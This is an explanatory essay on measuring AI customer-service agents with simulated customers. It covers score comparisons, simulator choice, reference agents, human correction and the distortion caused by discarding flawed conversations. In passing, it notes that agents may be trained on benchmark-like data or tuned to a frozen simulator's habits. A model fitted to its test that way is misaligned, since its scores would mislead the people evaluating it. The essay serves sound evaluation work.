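The telephone-domain scores of GLM-4.5-Air and an early version of Rufus-Air can be compared because both agents were tested with the same tasks, tools and scoring, with four runs per task. With three different Claude Sonnet models as the customer, Rufus-Air scored 84.4, 75.4 and 95.4 percent, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 31.8, 25.7 and 32.7 percent. Rufus-Air's lowest score is almost 43 points above GLM-4.5-Air's highest, so Rufus-Air is clearly better at this test. It is less certain that it would serve callers better, because its training data include a set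 named AReaL-tau2-data, and it may have been trained on conversations much like those in the test.

Some comparisons in the same experiment are too close to show which model is better. In retail, with Sonnet 5 as the customer, Rufus-Air led another open model, Nemotron-3-Super, by 0.2 points, or one conversation in 456. In the airline domain, Rufus-Air led Nemotron by one conversation in 200 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, but trailed it with the other two simulators.

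The final version of Rufus-Air scored 93.0 percent in telephone support with Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 98.8 percent on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with Qwen3-235B as the customer. The difference in simulators could account for the gap of less than 6 points, since replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5 raised the early Rufus-Air's score by 20 points. Testing both agents with the same simulator would remove this confounding, but it might not show which agent is better. The two highest scores on that leaderboard are both 99.1 percent, so the test has almost no room left to separate good agents.

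Steel's *τ-bench leaderboard*, which collects scores from many sources, doesn't give enough information to compare its first-place score with its sixth. Step-3.5-Flash is first with 88.2 percent, a score attributed to the developer's technical report without the domain, benchmark version or simulator. Claude Opus 4.5 is sixth with 70.2 percent, attributed to a Sierra evaluation with a "High" user simulator and a GPT-5.2 judge, although the leaderboard also describes τ-bench as having no model judge. The 18-point gap might reflect differences in the agents, simulators, tasks or scoring. The two scores don't belong in the same ranking until someone finds both in their original reports, with these details.

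A later version of Steel's page warns that the user simulator and the number of runs can differ between rows. It also adds scores that cover only the airline tasks, including a single-run score of 79.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's service. The same model scored 74.7 percent through Microsoft's Azure. The difference may be chance, but it shows that such a table can't reliably rank models whose scores are this close.

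### Keeping one simulator fixed

The easiest remedy is to test every agent with the same simulator and record its details. The record should include the user model's dated version as well as its name, the prompt, the temperature, the tools, the rule for ending conversations and the version of the benchmark code. Jain and Sandhu, for example, identify the exact revision of the τ²-bench code they used and mention their two changes to it.

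Testing every agent with the same simulator removes $U_j$ from every comparison and takes no extra work while the simulator stays unchanged. It doesn't remove the interaction between agent and simulator or make the simulator behave like a person. It may also become impossible to continue, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts. With an open-weight model, a tester can store a copy and run it for as long as the software works.

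Freezing an old user model also freezes its faults. If a simulated customer built in 2025 leaks its phone number or stops too early, it will still do so in 2028, and the scores will be comparable but won't accurately measure how agents perform with real customers. Testing every agent with the same simulator cancels only the faults that help or harm all agents equally. A customer who reveals everything at the start gives more help to agents that forget to ask questions than to those that would have asked, so this fault can favor the worse agent for years. Developers may also train their agents on conversations with the frozen customer until the agents suit its habits.

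The objection is a good reason to replace simulators from time to time, provided the change is disclosed. A benchmark's owner can keep the same simulator throughout one version, then introduce a better one under a new version number. Old scores remain valid for tracking progress on the old version. To relate scores from the two versions, the owner has to run some of the same agents with both simulators.

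### Testing every agent with several simulators

In a *crossed design*, every agent attempts the same tasks with every simulator. This shows directly whether the agents' order changes with the simulator, and it lets the tester estimate the interaction effects. The developers of Rufus-Air used this design with four agents and three simulators. On retail tasks, INTELLECT-3 scored 5.7 points more with Sonnet 4 than the agent and simulator effects alone would predict, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 3.9 points less. That is why the order of these two agents reversed when Sonnet 5 simulated the customer instead.

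With 278 tasks and four runs each, the experiment required 13,344 conversations, compared with 4,448 for a single simulator. The agent's fees can make the extra conversations expensive. On Princeton's leaderboard, one run of the 50 airline tasks cost $11.36 for the o4-mini agent in first place and $180.49 for a Claude Opus 4.1 agent that scored slightly lower. Each additional simulator adds roughly the cost of another run.

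A tester can get much of the benefit without extra conversations by dividing the runs among simulators. Suppose interaction effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_I$, and the tester runs *n* tasks *r* times with each of *s* simulators. The gap between two agents then has a variance of about

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_I^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n\,r\,s}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of a single conversation's result. Four runs with one simulator and one run with each of four simulators have the same second term, but the first term is four times smaller in the second case. After an allowance for chance, the Rufus-Air retail scores suggest a $\sigma_I$ of about 3 points. With 114 tasks, spreading four runs over four simulators would lower the standard error of the gap from about 5.2 points to 3.6. The three simulators in that experiment were all Claude models,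 so the interactions could be larger, and the benefit greater, with a more varied set.

When the runs are divided among simulators, the tester can no longer calculate pass^4 for any one of them. Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the simulators share, such as excessive politeness. In *EIBench*, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking from people who chatted with pairs of models and picked the better one. Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence that the result is robust on the benchmark than that people would agree with it.

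### Connecting two protocols with a reference agent

Sometimes the scores already exist and nobody can rerun every agent. A tester can then run one *reference agent* under both protocols and measure each of the other agents against it. If agent 1 has a score only under the first protocol and agent 2 only under the second, the corrected gap is

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{R1}) - (Y_{22} - Y_{R2})$$

where *R* is the reference agent. The effects of the simulators and the tasks cancel. Interaction effects remain, now including the reference agent's own. If all four scores rest on equally many conversations, the standard error from chance is about 1.4 times that of a direct comparison.

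The Rufus-Air retail data allow a trial of this method. Pretend that INTELLECT-3's only score is its 68.4 percent with Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.5-Air's only score is its 80.7 percent with Sonnet 5. INTELLECT-3 appears to be 12.3 points worse. Nemotron-3-Super, as the reference agent, scored 68.2 percent with Sonnet 4 and 86.4 percent with Sonnet 5, so the corrected gap is

$$(68.4 - 68.2) - (80.7 - 86.4) = 5.9$$

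in favor of INTELLECT-3. Its actual lead, averaged over the two simulators, was 3.2 points. The correction gets the direction right and comes much closer than the raw scores.

Adjusting scores with a shared reference agent fails in the HyperCLOVA telephone data. HyperCLOVA scored 92.3 percent with the GPT-5.1 customer, and GPT-5.1 scored 80.9 percent with the GPT-4.1 customer. HyperCLOVA therefore appears to lead by 11.4 points, although GPT-5.1 is 2.4 points ahead on average. The third agent in that test, Qwen3-235B, scored 24.2 percent with the GPT-5.1 customer and 20.5 percent with the GPT-4.1 customer. Subtracting this 3.7-point difference reduces HyperCLOVA's apparent lead only to 7.7 points. The GPT-5.1 customer raised HyperCLOVA's own score by 27 points, so the weak agent's gain was a poor measure of how much easier the test had become for a strong one.

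A reference agent should therefore have about the same ability as the agents being compared, and two or three are safer than one. Each reference agent requires only one additional test per protocol. However, the tester needs access to both complete protocols, so this method doesn't work if either simulator is unknown.

### Correcting the estimate with real people

None of these designs shows how well an agent would do with people. For that, a tester can have people repeat a random sample of the tasks with the same agent and use the difference to correct the simulated score:

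$$\hat{H} = \bar{S}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{H}_n - \bar{S}_n)$$

$\bar{S}_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated success rate on all tasks, while $\bar{H}_n$ and $\bar{S}_n$ are the human and simulated rates on the *n* sampled tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of all tasks in simulation. On 100 sampled tasks, it solves 78 percent with the simulator and 62 percent with people. Subtracting this 16-point difference from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 64 percent.

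The sample has to be random. If the tester picks tasks that the agent always or never solved in simulation, part of the difference will be regression to the mean.

The correction can make the estimate less precise if the simulator is bad at predicting which tasks will succeed with people. If the human and simulated results differ on 32 of the 100 tasks, roughly as they would with the best simulator Kantharuban and Mueller tested on this question, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.4 points. The 100 human conversations alone give 62 percent with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulation. When the human and simulated results have equal variance, the correction reduces the error only if their correlation is above 0.5. Averaging several simulated runs per task can raise that correlation. When the correlation is low, a tester can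 also apply only part of the correction.

Comparing two agents requires human conversations with both, because the difference between simulated and real customers may vary by agent. The 495 human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected all involved one agent. Collecting the same number with a second agent would give about a four in five chance of detecting a 9-point gap between the two agents' scores. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would take about 1,500 conversations per agent. These would cost about $8,000 per agent at the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid for each tutoring conversation, and the participants would still be playing assigned roles.

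### Why discarding bad conversations can mislead

When a simulated user invents an order number or hangs up too early, the agent may have helped cause the error. A vague question from the agent can lead the simulator to invent an answer, and a simulated customer can accept a forbidden refund only if the agent offers one. Discarding such conversations also removes the agent's mistakes from the results.

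Take two agents that each succeed in 60 of 100 conversations. Agent B asks confusing questions, so the simulator makes more errors with it:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 conversations | 60 | 60 |
| Conversations with a simulator error | 10 | 30 |
| Successes among these | 2 | 5 |
| Success rate after discarding them | 58 of 90 (64%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |

Discarding runs with simulator errors puts B 14 points ahead because B provokes more of those errors. It can also leave the two agents scored on different tasks. The simulator has more chances to make an error when a task has many conditions, so an agent that triggers errors easily will have more of its runs on hard tasks discarded.

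In Jain and Sandhu's telephone tests, removing every conversation in which Qwen3.6-35B broke a rule while playing the customer would have left only 29 of 114. Most of the other 85 had ended in success, and many of the violations, such as giving a phone number too soon, probably made no difference to the result.

Keeping every conversation has the opposite fault, since it blames the agent for errors it didn't cause. A tester can show how much this matters by counting the doubtful conversations first as failures and then as successes. Agent A's success rate would lie between 58 and 68 percent and agent B's between 55 and 85 percent, so the data don't establish which is better. Junjie Chen describes an audit of τ³-bench by Gao and Zhou that treats missing evidence this way. If *P* of *N* conversations have evidence of success and *U* are unclear, Gao and Zhou report the score as a range from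 *P*/*N* to (*P* + *U*)/*N*.

Dropping a task for both agents whenever the simulator errs with either one ensures that both are scored on the same tasks. But it still removes the tasks on which B's questions led the simulator to err, including any that A completed successfully. It is safer to find and fix the simulator's common errors in trial runs with several agents, then count every conversation in the real test.
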